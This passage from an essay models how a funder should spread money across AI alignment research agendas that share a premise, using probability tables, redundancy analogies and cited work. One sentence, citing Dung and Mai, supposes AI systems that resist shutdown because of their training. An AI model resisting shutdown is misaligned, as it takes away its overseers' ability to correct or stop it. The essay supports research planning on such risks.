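| Free and perfect test | 0.198 |
| Free test that is wrong one time in ten | 0.244 |
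| Perfect test that costs as much as one agenda | 0.304 |
| Free and perfect test, but the delay cuts each agenda's chance of success by 30 per cent | 0.327 |
| Test that is wrong one time in ten and costs as much as one agenda | 0.348 |

A good test is worth having even if the funder has to give up an agenda to pay for it, but an expensive and fallible test can be worse than none. Wrongly rejecting a true premise does more damage here than wrongly accepting a false one. A 10 per cent rate of wrong rejections adds 3.1 percentage points to the probability of total failure, while a 10 per cent rate of wrong acceptances adds 1.5, mainly because the premise is more likely to be true than false. The more likely a funder thinks the premise is to be false, the more they should worry about wrong acceptances.

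The funder can often make some use of the delay by starting the agendas and the test together, then moving the money when the result comes in. The critic agenda could begin with the experiment that most directly tests its premise that people judge programs better with the critic's help. If researchers built the critic properly first, as they may prefer, they would spend most of the money before learning whether the premise holds.

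Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives testing a similar place in the company's research strategy. It describes scenarios from optimistic ones, in which existing techniques are nearly enough, to pessimistic ones, in which the problem is essentially unsolvable, and calls learning which scenario holds one of the company's top priorities. In a pessimistic scenario, the company says, its job would be to gather evidence that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe and to warn the world. The figures in the table leave out the benefit of such evidence because they count only whether an agenda succeeds. Proof that a premise is false could also persuade developers not to build a system that depends on it.

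Anthropic also points out that such tests may fail because the most pessimistic scenarios could look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A test on today's systems might then wrongly support the premise, and repeating it would give the same wrong answer.

### Which engineering defences still work

Engineers have several defences against common-cause failure, but only some of them have a counterpart against a false premise.

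Physical separation has none. It can keep one fire or bankruptcy from ending several agendas, but it can't make their premise true.

A funder can back up one agenda with another that doesn't need its premise, just as a plant can back up a diesel generator with batteries, which don't need fuel. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) describes a small-scale version. Developers could directly specify a few obvious human preferences, such as breathable air, and have the AI system learn vaguer concepts, such as harm. Air pollution would then break the direct rule and also count as harm, so the system might still avoid it if either method failed.

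A funder can stagger agendas so that one reaches its crucial experiment before most of the money for the others is spent. This partly resembles the staggered testing of redundant equipment. If a plant tests two generators on the same day every four weeks, a fault that affects both can stay hidden for up to four weeks. If it tests them two weeks apart, and staff who find a fault in one also check the other, the fault can stay hidden for up to two weeks. The resemblance is only partial because a premise doesn't become false between tests, so testing at intervals doesn't shorten the time it has been false.

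A backup agenda works only if it doesn't depend on the premise that proved false. Dung and Mai give the example of AI systems that begin to resist shutdown because of how developers train them. Developers would then benefit from having another training method ready that makes such resistance less likely.

Backup research agendas are also harder to keep in reserve than spare pumps, because a team without money breaks up. In the discussion of *Uncorrelated Bets*, one commenter argues that a donor may have reason to support a charity that currently looks second best if it might otherwise close before new information shows that it is better. The three alternatives above may likewise need small grants to keep them going, because the figure of 0.198 is based on their being able to start as soon as the test shows the premise to be false.

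### Covering different assumptions

Krakovna's essay is an early argument for choosing alignment research in this way. She argues that safety research on future AI is inherently speculative, so different teams should work under different assumptions to increase the chance that at least some of those assumptions are right. For example, researchers who assume that future systems will resemble current ones tend to experiment on existing systems, while those who don't are more likely to work from first principles. She considers a line of research worthwhile if it helps cover the space of reasonable assumptions. Her example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

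A unique set of assumptions is a reason to consider an agenda, but the assumptions must also be reasonable, so the funder has to ask how likely they are to be true. Suppose an agenda relies on three unusual premises, independent of one another and of everything else in the portfolio, and the assessor has a credence of 0.3 in each. The probability that all three are true is 0.027. Even if the agenda has a 60 per cent chance of success when they are, its overall chance is 1.6 per cent, and funding it lowers the probability of total failure by about half a percentage point. A fourth agenda on the shared premise would lower it five times as much.

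Dung and Mai say that researchers should often prioritise techniques whose failures are less correlated with those of others, even over techniques that fail less often. The running example supports this. Adding agendas that rely on the shared premise can lower the probability of total failure by at most 4.5 percentage points, from 0.345 to 0.3, however many the funder adds. A single independent agenda with a 20 per cent chance of success lowers it by 6.9 points, so it is the better purchase even if it costs as much as ten of the others.

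The greater obstacle is the safety tax, meaning what developers give up by using a technique. The techniques that Dung and Mai found least correlated with the rest, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, were also the ones with a high safety tax. If developers would adopt an alternative technique only one time in three, its chance of success falls from 20 per cent to 6.7 per cent, which makes a fourth agenda on the shared premise a slightly better choice. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might pursue the high-tax techniques, because these projects don't face the same pressure as companies that fear falling behind.

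Good alternatives may also be hard to find. In 2022 the alignment company Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month programme to produce researchers with radically different agendas. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that none of the five participants met that goal. Two pursued their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. The organiser partly blamed recruitment, since Conjecture had advertised on websites that people interested in alignment already read, and the applicants were alike in many ways. Although this was one small programme, funders should not assume that they can commission an independent agenda whenever they want one, and they may have to look for researchers in other fields.

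### When researchers converge on one approach

A funder who pays for unusual agendas may be ignoring the judgement of the people who know the problem best. If able researchers start from different places and all end up with the same approach, that is evidence for the approach, and sending some of them elsewhere for variety could waste their time. The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes such a case in an AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). He says he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano came from "extremely different directions" to basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. He thinks researchers tend to converge the longer they stay in the field, because they learn where the main difficulties are.

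The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the researchers were. Wentworth acknowledges in the same interview that he had read writing associated with MIRI since college, followed the institute's work for years and attended its summer programme in 2019. He replies that many others with similar exposure did not adopt his views. That is a fair point, but it also means that researchers converge less reliably than his example suggests. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues more generally that most newcomers learn the field from established researchers and absorb their way of seeing the problem, which makes it difficult to explore a very different approach later. Agreement between a mentor and a former student is therefore weak evidence that both are right.

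Researchers can also converge on a problem without sharing a premise. They can agree that a question is central but have quite different ideas about how to answer it.

When researchers converge on a premise, the assessor can treat the convergence as evidence for it and check whether the decision changes. In the running example, suppose the convergence is twice as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. The credence that the premise is false then falls from 0.3 to about 0.18. An independent agenda with a 20 per cent chance of success is still better, because it lowers the probability of total failure by 4.6 percentage points, while a fourth agenda on the premise lowers it by 3.2. The fourth agenda becomes the better choice only if the convergence is more than about 3.3 times as likely when the premise is true, which brings the credence that it is false below about 0.11. Convergence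 among three researchers might be evidence that strong if they had never read each other's work, but probably not if they had read the same essays.

### When only expected benefit counts

Another objection is that diversification is for people who want to avoid risk, and a funder who wants to do the most good should choose the agendas with the highest expected benefit. *Uncorrelated Bets* bases its case for diversification on the example of a stock that has a 95 per cent chance of growing tenfold each year and a 5 per cent chance of becoming worthless. The stock is an excellent bet for one year, but someone who puts all their money into it every year for a century will almost certainly lose everything. A commenter objects that most charitable projects benefit people directly and don't produce money to reinvest, so their returns don't compound. Others reply that a movement's reputation and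 ability to attract people do compound.

The commenter is right that the argument from investing doesn't apply to most research grants, and correlation doesn't change the expected number of successes. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) compares two models of a fund with 40 investments, each with a 4 per cent chance of becoming a "unicorn", a start-up worth at least a billion dollars. The fund averages 1.6 unicorns whether or not the investments are correlated. Similarly, the three agendas in the running example average 1.26 successes, and would do so even if they were independent.

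But the expected number of successes is the right measure only if every success adds the same benefit. In the American Economic Association's *Diversifying college applications* (2026), an interview with Ali and Shorrer, Ali contrasts investors, who receive the average return on all their assets, with applicants, who can attend only one college. An acceptance therefore benefits an applicant only if every college they prefer has rejected them. If one successful agenda is enough, the expected benefit is the value of solving the problem times the probability that at least one agenda succeeds. A funder who cares only about expected benefit, and not about risk, should then choose the independent agenda.

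The objection does succeed if further successes are valuable enough. Let the first success be worth 1 and each further success w. A fourth agenda on the shared premise then adds an expected benefit of

0.027(1 − w) + 0.42w

and an independent agenda with a 20 per cent chance of success adds

0.069(1 − w) + 0.2w

The two are equal when w is about 0.16, so the funder should choose the agenda on the shared premise if a second success is worth more than about a sixth of the first. In alignment research, it plausibly could be. If every finished technique misses some dangerous behaviour, a second technique that catches part of what the first missed could be worth much more than a sixth of the first. The case for covering different premises is therefore strongest when the main danger is having no workable technique. A funder who is already fairly confident of getting one should give more weight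 to each agenda's overall chance of success.

### When one success is not enough

If developers need several of their agendas to succeed, a shared premise can even be an advantage. The table compares the three agendas of the running example with three independent agendas that each have the same 42 per cent chance of success.

| Successes needed | Probability with the shared premise | Probability if independent |
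|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.655 | 0.805 |
| At least two | 0.454 | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.151 | 0.074 |

Correlated agendas are more likely to fail together, but also to succeed together. In the venture capital study, the correlated fund was more likely than the independent one to produce three or more unicorns. *Putting all eggs in one basket* (2024) explains mathematically why concentrating risk can be the best strategy when success in every venture is worth more than the combined gains from several partial successes.

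If developers need at least two successes, the choice of a fourth agenda changes. Another agenda on the shared premise raises the probability of getting them by 12 percentage points, while the independent agenda, which has a 20 per cent chance of success, raises it by 4.

The extreme case is two agendas in series, meaning that developers need both to succeed. Suppose each agenda is certain to succeed if its premise is true, and a funder has a credence of 0.7 in each premise. Both agendas succeed with probability 0.7 if they share a premise, but with probability 0.49 if they rely on two independent ones. The funder should then keep the two agendas on the same premise and look for a second complete pair that shares a different premise. If the two pairs' premises are independent, at least one pair succeeds with probability 0.91.
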